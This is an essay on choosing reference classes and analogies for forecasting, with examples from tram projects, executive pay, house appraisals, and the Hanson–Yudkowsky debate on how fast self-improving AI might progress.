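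Even data on thousands of wars wouldn't remove the other difficulty, which is that each war affects the chance of the next. Gilboa and colleagues compare estimating that chance to aiming at a moving target. By contrast, when one patient's operation fails, the doctor learns something about Mary's chances, but the failure doesn't usually change them. It might if the same surgeon operates on her and has just been sued for malpractice. Gilboa and colleagues say they know of no intuitive method for assigning an objective probability to an event like the next war.

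This exception covers much of what people most want to forecast. Some forecasts of war may still be better than others, and the forecasters in the tournaments did well on roughly this kind of political question. But when two forecasters disagree about which past crises count, they can't expect to settle it from the records.

### Too few cases for AI

Some questions about AI meet more of these conditions than others. Someone who wants to predict scores on a new benchmark can look at many earlier ones, which have clear dates and results. She can test her similarity measure by hiding each benchmark's results, predicting them from the benchmarks that came before and seeing which features helped. The cases aren't independent, because developers learn from earlier tests and the same few companies keep appearing, so she has less evidence than the same number of independent cases would give her.

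The past cases in the three classes from the 2010 dispute give no reason to prefer one set of similarity weights to another. Hanson's class contains two jumps in growth, about 250 times for farming and about 60 times for industry. If we hide one jump and predict it from the rest of the class, only the other is left, and a weighted average of one case is that case, whatever its weight. Every similarity measure therefore predicts 60 for farming and 250 for industry, and all of them are wrong by the same amount. Yudkowsky's class also has only two cases, so it has the same problem. Taw's class of failed prophecies is much larger, but every outcome in it is the same, so every measure predicts them all perfectly.

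Combining electricity, computers, the internet and other technologies would produce a larger class with more varied outcomes. A forecaster could then learn something about which features go with slow adoption, such as the need to rebuild factories. But no technology in that class could take over the work of the people improving it, the feature Yudkowsky thinks matters most. Leaving this feature out because it never varied gives a forecast close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, while giving it a very large weight makes every earlier technology almost irrelevant. As with the driverless trams, the past data fit both choices equally well.

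The first clear case of AI taking over that work would be informative, as Poland was in 1989. If growth then jumped, the leave-one-out rule would probably favour counting the new feature. But it would favour any other feature unique to that case just as strongly. A forecaster who waited for the case would also have no forecast before it happened.

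## Can knowledge of causes choose which likenesses count?

The planner could not learn from her four old tram lines how much weight to give driverless trams, because all four had drivers. But an engineer might tell her that safety inspectors have to approve the control software before a driverless line can open, and that approval often takes longer than expected. That would be a reason to give the feature a lot of weight, and it comes from knowing how cities build tram lines. Many philosophers who study analogy think that this kind of knowledge separates good analogies from bad ones. If so, it may also help a forecaster choose a reference class.

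### Life on Mars

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets, since they resemble Earth in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out his argument using a layout that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 for arguments of this kind. The table below follows that layout, with a row added for oceans.

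| Feature | Earth | Mars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Has at least one moon | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Turns on an axis | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Has oceans | Yes | No | Differing |
| Supports life | Yes | Unknown | Inferred |

Someone who counts likenesses just compares two planets feature by feature. Hesse also looked at how the features of one planet depend on each other. She required a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred one. If having a moon does nothing to make Earth habitable, the moons of Mars are no reason to expect life there. She also required that the known differences include nothing essential to that connection. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones, but a fluid is conserved and heat turned out not to be. Hesse thought this discovery made the analogy unacceptable.

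Her causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He guessed that lightning would also share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal rods. He knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve, but they had always occurred together, which was reason enough to try the experiment.

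Ignoring causes altogether is worse, because a likeness can count against the conclusion. For example, one could argue that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was. A rule that adds up likenesses would therefore make life more probable on Mars today than it was then. But cold makes life harder, so the argument from Antarctica supports life on ancient Mars better.

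According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Bartha requires anyone who argues from an analogy to state how the known features are connected to the inferred one in the familiar case. He also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

Suppose the manager planning the olefin plant argues that other plants with a new process opened late, so hers probably will too. On Bartha's account, she has to explain how the newness caused the delays. Perhaps engineers found serious faults only when they first ran the process at full scale. In that case, a plant from another industry is a good comparison if its engineers had the same problem, while an olefin plant with a familiar process is a poor one. If her own engineers have already run the new process at full scale in a test plant, the analogy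 fails, even if the plants are alike in many other ways.

Bartha mainly wanted to establish when an analogy makes a conclusion plausible enough to investigate. A forecaster also needs a probability, since a delay can be plausible at 20 percent or at 80. To estimate that probability, the manager still has to look up how the comparable plants turned out.

### Two Mustangs

One comparable case is sometimes enough to support a conclusion about another. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell imagine that Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang, with the same design and engine and in equally good condition. If one car is worth about $3,500, the other almost certainly is too. But if one is red, that is no reason to think the other is. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so no measure of overall similarity can explain why only the first argument is good.

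The explanation is that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its price and don't determine its colour. Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a *determination rule*. If F(x) stands for the listed features of a car x, and G(x) for its price, the rule is that for any two cars x and y,

if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

The rule contains no prices, so nobody can work out what a Mustang is worth from the rule alone. But anyone who also knows the price of one matching car can deduce the price of the other. More matching cars would only help check whether the rule is true.

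This helps explain when a forecaster needs a whole class. The features a planner can observe don't determine how late a tram line opens, so she needs many lines to find out how much the delay varies among lines that share those features. If the features did determine the delay, a single precedent would be enough.

A determination rule can also overrule an impression of likeness. In another of their examples, a computer program has to infer the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. Giuseppe is an Italian man of the same height who speaks Italian. Jill is a British woman, two inches shorter, who speaks English. Giuseppe has more in common with Jack than Jill does, but the program is given the rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss), so it infers Jack's language from Jill's and never compares heights.

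But people seldom have such a rule when they need an analogy. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed correctly that it would also relieve pain like morphine. Nobody then had a complete list of the features that make a drug a painkiller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that establishing one would have been at least as hard as justifying his guess. The planner is in the same position, because no list of features determines when a tram line will open. At best she might find features that determine its chance of opening late.

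### What divides a class

Wesley Salmon (1971) applies the same idea to chances in *Statistical Explanation*. He calls a feature *statistically relevant* to an outcome within a class if the members with that feature have the outcome at a different rate from the class as a whole. A class is *homogeneous* if no relevant feature divides it, and Salmon proposes that we stop narrowing a class once it is homogeneous.

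Suppose a planner has records of 80 tram lines.

| Group | Lines | Opened late | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Lines on the surface | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Lines in a tunnel | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Tunnel lines with red trams | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Tunnel lines with other trams | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The full set isn't homogeneous, because tunnel lines open late at a different rate from the rest. Among the tunnel lines, the colour of the trams makes no difference. If no other factor does either, the 20 tunnel lines are a homogeneous class, and a new tunnel line has a 70 percent chance of opening late. Using only the tunnel lines with red trams would give the same rate from half as many records.

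Reichenbach told forecasters to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but Salmon told them to use the broadest homogeneous one. This answers the worry that a class will keep shrinking until it contains only John Smith. In Salmon's example, John Smith is a forty-two-year-old American steeplejack with advanced lung cancer. His age, job and illness belong in the description because they affect how long he is likely to live, but his eye colour and his car's number plate don't.

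Under Salmon's definition of a good reference class, a feature counts only if someone could identify it without already knowing the outcome. Otherwise "opened late" would be a relevant feature, and it would divide the 80 lines into one group with a rate of 100 percent and another with a rate of zero.

Salmon admits that the rule has gaps. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn in a way that isn't random. A quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are red, and nothing relevant divides either set further. The second draw is the only one in both sets, so the rule gives it two probabilities, which is the same problem the consumptive Englishman raised.

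A more serious difficulty is knowing that a class is homogeneous. Salmon thought that something probably determines which streptococcus infections respond to penicillin, although doctors might not know what it is. He called a class "epistemically homogeneous" if nobody yet knows how to divide it, and was content for people to use such a class in the meantime. Checking features one at a time isn't enough, because two features may matter only in combination, as sex and age did for the invented reoffenders. A later article, also called *Statistical Explanation*, argues that scientific explanations can't in general meet Salmon's standard. Even if that is true, a forecaster can still use the standard to improve a class without making it perfect.

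Statistical relevance is also different from causation. Suppose tram lines with outside consultants open late more often than others, because cities hire consultants for their most difficult projects. Having a consultant is then relevant in Salmon's sense, but firing the consultant wouldn't speed up the work. In *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, Shalizi points out that Salmon's formulas don't separate relevance from causation, although Salmon understood the difference.

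A planner who only wants a forecast can treat the hiring of consultants as a warning sign of delays without knowing why it works. But if a new law made every city hire them, the sign would stop working. A planner who knew why consultants and delays had gone together would expect this, while one who knew only the rates would keep forecasting delays until the records reflected the change. Knowing causes is most useful when conditions change, but that is also when past records are least useful for checking whether one has the causes right.

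### Mountains on the moon

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that philosophers should stop looking for general rules about good analogies. Each attempt to repair the simple rule that things alike in some ways are alike in others has added conditions that need theories of their own. Hesse's requirement, for example, depends on what counts as a cause, and she listed several rival accounts of causation. On Norton's view, a particular fact about the two cases justifies each good inference, and people have to investigate the cases to find it.

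One of his examples is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then joined the bright part, much as sunlight on Earth reaches mountain peaks before it spreads to the plains. He concluded that the points were mountain peaks and used geometry to estimate that the highest was about four miles tall.

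Norton thinks the similarity between the moon and Earth contributed little to Galileo's conclusion, which depended on the fact that straight rays of sunlight make shadows on the moon in the same way as on Earth. Given that fact, Galileo could just as well have compared the moon to someone turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. The likeness between the moon's large dark depressions and seas was just as striking, but no such fact supported an inference from it, and the depressions contain no water.

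Engineers treat some analogies as facts to measure. When hot gas flows through a cooler tube, it loses momentum through friction with the walls, and it also loses heat to them. The nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds proposed that both losses happen in the same way. A modern version of his analogy is

f / 8 = St,

where f measures the friction and St, the Stanton number, measures how fast heat passes to the walls. If this is right, an engineer can measure friction, which is fairly easy, and calculate the heat transfer, which is much harder to measure. Nobody decides whether to trust the formula by counting how many ways momentum resembles heat. Engineers tested it and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow, and fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

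Norton's advice suits the planner well. She needs to find out whether inspectors approve tram software the same way they approve software for driverless metros. If they do, the metros' records are good evidence about how long approval will take. She doesn't need a general theory of how much novelty matters to answer that question.

His approach is less helpful when people disagree about the connecting fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the approach then offers no useful way to evaluate an analogy. Forecasts of AI have this problem. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree that a shared fact must connect farming with self-improving AI, and still disagree about whether there is one.

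### Hammers and neural networks

Yudkowsky had described Hanson's use of past growth as reasoning from surface likeness. Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. A hammer's length, head mass and recoil matter when we calculate how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter when we decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask with the same colour and texture is relevantly similar to the hammer for a decorator, but not for someone packing a toolbox. Goodman had made much the same point about purposes, but Hanson was more hopeful. He thought that people have built up a large stock of useful *abstractions*, ways of describing things that keep some details and drop others, and that economists' studies of innovation and growth supply good ones for AI.

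In the comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson added that inside and outside views differ only in degree. An outside view mostly uses features widely known to be useful, while an inside view uses features of a thing's inner workings and longer chains of inference. He thought the important question was how well grounded the abstractions are. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he recommended checking them against examples and against related abstractions that ought to give the same answer. His main criticism of discussions of AI risk was that they failed to do this.

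In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky argues that no law makes things that share one property share another. A computer chip has beads of solder and an abacus has beads, but the chip can add because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because it has beads. He concedes that likeness is sometimes a good guide, but says that by the time we can rely on it, we generally have some idea why it holds. He therefore preferred weak predictions from causes when predicting AI.

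His best reply to Hanson is that testing an abstraction on familiar cases doesn't show that it applies to unfamiliar ones. He accepted that Hanson's principles worked for human economies but doubted that they carried over to machines. He also suggested removing labels such as "singularity" from the past events and asking how much the bare facts about the spread of farming imply about self-improving AI, which he thought was very little.

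Hanson's best reply is that Yudkowsky was using abstractions too. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out many details, and Hanson asked why leaving them out was reasonable and how well other people had done with the same terms. Describing the inside of a process isn't enough, since people can be wrong about that too. Hanson's reply seems only to put both men under the same obligation to show that their chosen features matter for AI, which neither could do from past cases alone.

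Yudkowsky's main example of bad reasoning from likeness was the hope that a neural network would be intelligent because it resembled a brain, which he compared to voodoo. He added that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how the design would produce intelligence. The leading AI systems are now neural networks, and their builders still can't fully explain how they work. He was right that resembling a brain doesn't guarantee intelligence, since earthworms have neurons too. But he was wrong that builders must first understand intelligence, and that was a causal claim of the kind he wanted to use in place of analogies.

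Hanson applied his own approach in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements and few large ones. His evidence was the record of the best locomotives since about 1800 and the distribution of citations across research papers. He expected AI to progress in the same way and thought human-level AI was probably at least a century off. Progress since then makes a century look far too long.

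The general pattern has held up better than the date. METR found that the length of tasks models can complete keeps doubling, which is compatible with many modest improvements in quick succession. Hanson's long forecast also depended on other judgments, including that the AI boom of 2019 looked much like earlier booms and that researchers were not close to their goal. His studies of innovation provided evidence about the usual size of the steps but not about how many remained.

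### The inside view in the outside view

The objector can now argue more precisely that the outside view contains part of an inside view. A reference class gives a good forecast only if its members share the features that affect the outcome. People often learn which features those are by understanding how the process works, and that understanding belongs to the inside view.

This is often true, but the size of that part varies greatly. Given enough records, a statistician can find that smokers get cancer more often without knowing anything about lungs, though she still relies on someone's decision to record smoking and on the assumption that the pattern will last. The planner with the driverless trams is at the other extreme, since she bases her choice of comparison almost entirely on what the engineer told her about inspectors.

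The planner's forecast can be more reliable than the engineer's schedule, because people can be good at knowing which features matter even when they are bad at forecasting the outcome in detail. Davies and Russell point out that no theory comes close to predicting a country's vocabulary and grammar from other facts about the country. Yet everyone knows that nationality is a good guide to a person's native language.

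Seymour Fox is an even better example because he did both tasks within minutes. He wrote down a forecast for his own team that was far too short, then recalled suitable teams for comparison. He was much better at judging which teams were comparable than at predicting how the work would go.

The first task is easier because the size of the effect comes from the records. Suppose the engineer is right that software approval delays driverless lines, but allows only two months for it. The planner finds twelve driverless metros that needed the same approval, and half of them opened at least 14 months late. She has used his knowledge of what matters but replaced his estimate of the delay with the record of those metros. If she had relied on his schedule, her forecast would have included his mistake about the length of the delay.

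She can also test some beliefs about relevance before her own line opens, by dividing the class and comparing the rates. This is worth doing because such beliefs can be badly wrong. Salmon mentions the old Chinese custom of making loud noise during a lunar eclipse to bring back the moon. The moon always returned, but it also returned when people kept quiet. How much a mistake matters also depends on its direction. If the planner with 80 lines wrongly thinks that the colour of the trams matters, she loses some records but still gets 70 percent for a tunnel line. If she wrongly thinks that tunnels don't matter, she forecasts 40 percent, which is 30 points too low.

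Someone who wants a low forecast can deny that tunnels matter, just as he can shorten a schedule. But a colleague with the same records can show him the two rates, while nobody can prove that a schedule is too short until the project overruns it.

This division of labour doesn't work for self-improving AI. Suppose Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that it matters greatly whether AI can take over the work of improving AI. They could look for partial precedents, such as Engelbart's tools for building better tools or the use of computers to design new computers. But people still did much of the work in all of these, so the records can't show how much faster progress becomes when AI takes over. Causal knowledge might still support a weak prediction, for example that progress could speed up a great deal. But a forecaster would have to estimate the size of the speedup from causal reasoning alone, without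 a class of past cases to check it against.

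## Is a broad class more neutral than a single precedent?

Knowledge of causes didn't settle which past events Hanson and Yudkowsky should have used. In a dispute like theirs, it is tempting to say that whoever has more cases is at least being more neutral. Whether that is true depends on what "neutral" means. It could mean that the forecaster

- makes no judgment of similarity,
- chooses cases without regard to how they turned out,
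- can't easily bend the result toward an answer she wants, or
- lets other people check what she did.

Choosing a broad class and choosing a single precedent both require a judgment of similarity, so neither is neutral in that sense. A planner needs a reason to put 20 tram lines in a class, just as she needs a reason to cite a single line.

Either method can be neutral, in the sense of ignoring outcomes, but neither always is. A city that always forecasts from its most recent tram line, whether that line opened early or late, uses a single precedent but doesn't pick it for its outcome. Hanson's class of growth jumps has more than one member, but it leaves out every invention that didn't change the rate of growth. So if a broad class has an advantage, it must be that the class is harder to manipulate or easier to check.

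### Ten precedents or a hundred cases

Suppose an outcome occurs independently in 20 percent of cases. An advocate who wants her audience to expect it knows ten past cases similar enough to cite, and needs only one in which it occurred. The chance that it occurred in none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so she will find a precedent about 89 percent of the time. Her opponent needs a case in which it didn't occur, and will fail to find one only about once in ten million times. Both can therefore usually cite a precedent.

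The advocate may now cite any one of ten separate classes of ten cases each, which someone fixed before looking at any outcomes. To claim that the outcome usually occurs, she needs a class in which it occurred at least six times. The chance of that is about 0.64 percent for a given class, and 1 − 0.9936¹⁰, or about 6 percent, for at least one of the ten.

The protection disappears if she can also choose the members. About 20 of the 100 cases will have had the outcome, and there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least ten will have, which is enough to fill a class of ten with only those cases.

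| What the advocate may do | Chance that she finds support |
|---|---|
| Cite one precedent that someone fixed blind | 20% |
| Pick one precedent out of ten by its outcome | 89% |
| Cite one class of ten that someone fixed blind | 0.6% |
| Pick one of ten such classes by its outcomes | 6% |
| Pick ten cases out of 100 by their outcomes | Almost 100% |

Even with a single precedent, blind selection cuts her chance from 89 to 20 percent. Using ten cases instead of one cuts it much further, but only if they were chosen without regard to their outcomes. A broader class therefore adds to the advantage of blind selection but can't replace it.

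The class also needs an explicit rule for membership, because small changes add up. Suppose the outcome occurred in two of the ten cases in a class. The advocate drops three of the other eight as "not really comparable" and adds two overlooked cases in which it did occur. The rate rises from 20 percent to 44 percent, or 4 in 9. She might be able to defend each of the five changes, but a rule she had stated in advance would have allowed few of them.

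The 6 percent figure makes the classes look safer than they are, because a majority is a demanding target. If the advocate only wants the outcome to look twice as common as it is, she has a 72 percent chance of finding a class with a rate of at least 40 percent. With 50 cases in each class, that chance falls to about 1 percent.

The calculation also assumes that every class has the same underlying rate, leaving a planner only chance differences to exploit. Real classes often have different rates, so one who wants a small allowance for overruns can still class her guided busway with the roads, however many roads the records cover.

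### Highly paid peers

Company boards usually set a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at a group of peer companies, which is their reference class. Since December 2006, American rules have required large listed firms that do this to name the peers. Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, collected the peer lists of 657 firms, which named about 18 companies on average. They matched each chosen peer by industry, size, prominence and whether executives had moved between the companies with another company that the firm could have chosen instead.

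At the median firm, the chosen peers paid their chief executives about $470,000 more than the matched companies did, a difference of 11 percent. The difference was 19 percent at firms with 16 peers or fewer and 6 percent at firms with more. Faulkender and Yang suggest that a long list of high-paying companies is harder to justify. It also takes fewer such companies to raise the median of a short list. The larger class was therefore harder to skew, as in the calculation, but firms with long lists still favoured high-paying peers.

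A list can be biased even if no entry on it is absurd. Richard Grasso's $187 million pay package as head of the New York Stock Exchange caused an outcry. Under him, the exchange compared itself with banks and insurers, many of them several times its size, and with no other stock exchange. But senior people did move between the exchange and large financial companies, so the exchange was arguably competing with those companies for the same executives.

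Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2017), in *Peer choice in CEO compensation*, propose a kinder explanation, that firms choose highly paid peers to reward talent that outsiders can't observe. If so, boards were matching on a relevant feature missing from the data. But the difference in pay was 16 percent at firms whose chief executive had held the job for more than five and a half years, against 4 percent at other firms. That fits better with executives gaining influence over their boards, though the talent explanation is still possible, since boards may also keep talented executives longer.

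### Two appraisals of one house

House valuations are a more direct test of what happens when someone knows which answer other people want. An appraiser finds a few recent sales of similar homes, adjusts each price for differences, and weights the adjusted prices to get a single value. This is close to a forecaster's similarity-weighted average.

Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, studied 8,533 foreclosed American homes that two appraisers had valued within six months, with no alterations in between. The first appraiser worked before there was a buyer, and the second knew the price a buyer had agreed to pay. The second appraisers chose more expensive sales for comparison than the first and made larger upward adjustments. If a plain average would have fallen short of the agreed price, they also gave more weight to the expensive sales. Their valuations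 were 4.2 percent higher on average, after allowing for changes in local prices. In the published version, Eriksen and colleagues add that the second appraisers' valuations were more than twice as likely to reach the agreed price.

Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the price a buyer has just agreed to is evidence of what a house is worth. But the lender already knows that price and is paying for an independent check on it.

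The first appraisers could see what each comparison home had sold for, so their selection wasn't strictly outcome-blind. But they had no agreed price to aim at, and this seems to have been enough to change which homes they picked. They still had to use judgment, and the two appraisers of a house gave it the same condition rating only 56 percent of the time.

This is encouraging for forecasters who know too much history to choose cases blindly, because they can leave the choice to someone with no stake in the answer. It may also help explain why the tournament forecasters who chose their own classes did well, since they gained only from being accurate.

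### Choosing blind with a good memory

Someone who debates the future of AI usually knows how electricity, nuclear power and the internet turned out. She can write down a rule for her reference class before looking anything up, but she will already know many of the cases it includes. "Technologies that replaced human muscle" sounds like a rule about features, yet she may have thought of it because she remembered the steam engine and the tractor. People also remember technologies that had large effects and forget most of the others.

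AI Impacts, a research group, had a related problem when it looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes gathering about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. The group avoided measures that someone could construct to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which jumped when her household found the cheapest shop. Of the trends it investigated, 32 percent had at least one jump that was equal to a century of earlier progress and clearly broke an established trend.

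AI Impacts warns that its cases are "heavily skewed" toward jumps because it searched for them, to learn how easy they are to find and when they happen. It offers the figure only as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to estimate a base rate for big jumps using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Its editors were probably not thinking about jumps when they compiled it. He judged that 12 of the 50, or 24 percent, had a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent. On these figures, choosing cases because they looked abrupt made jumps seem about four times as common.

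The comparison is rough, partly because he guessed the third. A commenter also pointed out that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover a whole field, which is more likely to contain a jump somewhere. The list also omits technologies that came to nothing, so it is a better guide for AI than for an invention that may never leave the laboratory.

Sempere's selection of technologies was nearly blind, but he still had to judge which ones had jumped, mostly from their Wikipedia articles. He suspected that his interest in the subject would make him see too many jumps. For AI, he raised his estimate from roughly 10 percent to 30 percent, using his forecasting experience rather than a formal method. His final figure therefore depends more on his views about AI than on the list.

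So a debater who knows the history of technology can still be unaware of parts of it. She knows that factories were slow to adopt electric motors, but probably not how many years each of 50 technologies took to reach half of its eventual users. If she fixes a rule and someone else looks up the numbers, her knowledge of the famous cases will have less effect. She can also borrow a category that experts were already using, as Hanson recommends, because they didn't create it to win this argument. But if several are available, she still has to choose one.

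### Stating the rule first

The simplest remedy is to publish the membership rule before looking up the outcomes. A critic can then search for cases that fit the rule but are missing from the class.

This makes it harder to correct honest mistakes. Suppose a planner's rule is "all tram lines opened in Europe since 2000", which gives her 20 lines, 8 of them late. She then discovers that one of the punctual lines is a museum tram that carries tourists around a park. It plainly doesn't belong, but removing it raises the late rate from 40 to 42 percent, and she would have been less likely to look into it if she had wanted a low figure. The best she can do is report both rates. A published rule also gives little protection if she wrote ten rules, looked up all the outcomes and published the one she liked best.

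Publishing a list of peers doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Faulkender and Yang (2012), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism*, followed firms for three more years after a rule required them to name their peers. The bias toward peers with highly paid executives didn't shrink. Firms added companies with highly paid executives and dropped some with lower-paid ones. The bias grew only at firms where large investors such as pension funds held few shares. Those investors have a reason to check the list and some power over the board. The rule also didn't require firms to explain why they left other companies out.

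### Several classes at once

A forecaster can also use more than one class. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. One class is men of his age in North Korea, where male life expectancy is 68. Another is his family. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Kim is the only member of a third class, dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Qaddafi was killed by rebels after giving up his nuclear programme.

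Manheim, a superforecaster, argues that a reference class depends on a model of the world. A demographer and a political scientist will put Kim in different classes because they have different ideas about what might kill him. So Manheim accepts most of the objection to the outside view and advises forecasters to consult many models.

The easiest way to do this is to report the result for each class, as Davidson did for his rival assumptions about AI. Readers can then see how much the choice of class matters. But someone who has to set a budget needs a single figure, and she may learn nothing from a range of 30 to 80 percent except that she doesn't know the answer.

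In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) recommends combining the classes instead, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. He compares this to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and the fact that you usually like Asian food. He would then adjust the result for anything unusual about the present case. If you have just eaten a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, you should expect to enjoy that dinner less.

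Combining classes can reduce error. Suppose three classes put a tram line's chance of delay at 30, 50 and 80 percent, and the true chance is 45. These estimates are wrong by 15, 5 and 35 points, or about 18 on average, while their average of 53 percent is wrong by about 8. The error of the average estimate is never larger than the average error of the individual estimates, and it is smaller whenever some are too high and others too low. If they are all wrong in the same direction, averaging doesn't help. That could happen with AI if every class consists of technologies that only people could improve.

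Combining classes also makes the forecast harder for one person to skew when different people supply the classes. If five classes are weighted equally, swapping one with a rate of 30 percent for one with a rate of 80 percent moves the forecast by only 10 percentage points.

But the forecaster has to decide which classes to combine. If she adds a fourth class, "light rail lines", which has a rate of 30 percent and mostly the same members as the class of tram lines, the plain average of the classes above falls from 53 to 48 percent. She could lower it further by adding more classes of the same kind. A commenter on Manheim's post noted that the possible classes for forecasting Tesla's share price include every set of stocks over every period, so the list has no natural end.

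Including every possible class doesn't solve this. The planner has records of 80 tram lines, 40 percent of them late. If she averages the rates of every class she could form from them, each line appears in the same number of classes of each size, so every line has the same influence. The average is then 40 percent, whether or not her new line runs in a tunnel. This is close to Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem. The average can reflect the new line's features only if she leaves out some classes or gives some more weight than others.

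When she chooses and weights the classes, she is in effect judging how similar each line is to hers. Suppose she gives half the weight to a class of ten lines and half to a class of five. A line only in the larger class gets 5 percent of the total weight, a line only in the smaller class gets 10 percent, and a line in both gets 15 percent.

Even the method of averaging can matter. Another commenter described a dispute over whether a well-known prisoner would live to the end of 2020. Death rates for women her age gave a 0.3 percent chance of death, but someone else thought those rates were a poor starting point because most of the danger to her wasn't from natural causes. Suppose a rival estimate is 10 percent. The plain average of the two is about 5 percent. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives about 2 percent.

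Records can sometimes remove the need for weights. Roth and Tolbert describe a technique called *multicalibration*, which makes a model's forecasts match the records in every class on a list, even when the classes overlap. Someone still has to supply the list, and unless the list included classes that combine age and sex, the technique would miss the error in the invented reoffending example.

Muehlhauser's last step, adjusting the combined result, brings back the inside view and another chance to skew the forecast, and he says it requires great care. One of his examples of a successful inside view is the prediction that heat would stop computer processors from getting faster around 2005, after decades of steady gains. The trend did break in 2004. A researcher who later read the industry's technical forecasts reported in the comments that engineers had warned of the problem and got the timing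 about right. But he had found nobody who predicted that it would stop the trend, and the industry's targets remained far too high until 2007. Muehlhauser chose the example in 2013 because he knew how it had turned out, so it is weaker evidence for adjusting forecasts than it first appears.

### When there is an explanation

Manheim doubts that better weights are the answer. For share prices, he would start with a model in which prices move at random, then look at how much they have varied in the past. He says he beat other superforecasters on such questions by using the probabilities implied by option prices. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price.

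Armstrong (2017) goes further in *The Outside View isn't magic*, arguing that the outside view is ordinary induction, much like fitting a statistical formula to past projects. He thinks it is useful mainly as a warning that a forecaster is biased or has left something out of her model. Once she has a good explanation of what happens, he says, she no longer has to argue over which reference class to use, a dispute known as "reference class tennis".

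His example is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, they will find ways to raise the scores without teaching any better. The same doesn't happen when a central bank uses interest rates to raise national output. The manager of a shoe factory could falsify his sales, which count towards output, but the effect would be tiny and he would gain nothing. The law applies when the people who can manipulate a measure also benefit from doing so. Anyone who knows this can tell the two cases apart without arguing over whether output is "like" a test score.

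This works well for test scores because people agree on the explanation, but less well for Hanson's series of growth jumps. Armstrong points out that the series has very few data points, which someone may have selected to fit. He also thinks that farming and industry have separate explanations, so no common cause is likely to extend the series to AI. A commenter replied that both may have followed from changes in how innovations spread, and that Armstrong had given no strong reason to think otherwise. Armstrong's point about selection seems sound, but the reply shows that people can disagree about explanations as easily as about classes.

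### One case at close range

The best argument for a single precedent is that people can examine it. If a report states that 8 of 20 comparable tram lines opened late, few readers will learn that three of the eight were late because the same contractor went bankrupt. Someone who cites a single tram line has to describe it, and her audience can ask about each similarity and difference.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, turned this into a routine. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) lists their five questions: what we know about the situation, what is unclear, what we are presuming, how the situation is like the past events that come to mind, and how it is different. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, they hoped to slow leaders down and keep them from treating an analogy as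 an answer.

They approved of how President Kennedy's advisers argued over a precedent during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some compared a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison was worthless. One difference was that Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing such missiles there. But the argument also brought out a likeness that still troubled the others: the United States would be attacking a much smaller country without warning. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

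An average over past air strikes wouldn't have shown that similarity. But the advisers were mainly asking whether a strike would be right and how it would look to others, not estimating a probability.

Studying one case closely can also improve a forecast. Suppose a driverless metro opened 14 months late, and the planner learns from the project's files that software approval caused 11 months of the delay and a flooded depot caused the other 3. She now has good reason to expect a similar approval delay but hardly any reason to expect another flood. An average delay for 12 metros wouldn't have separated the two causes. If she also had a determination rule for approval times, one well-understood case would be enough to forecast the next approval time.

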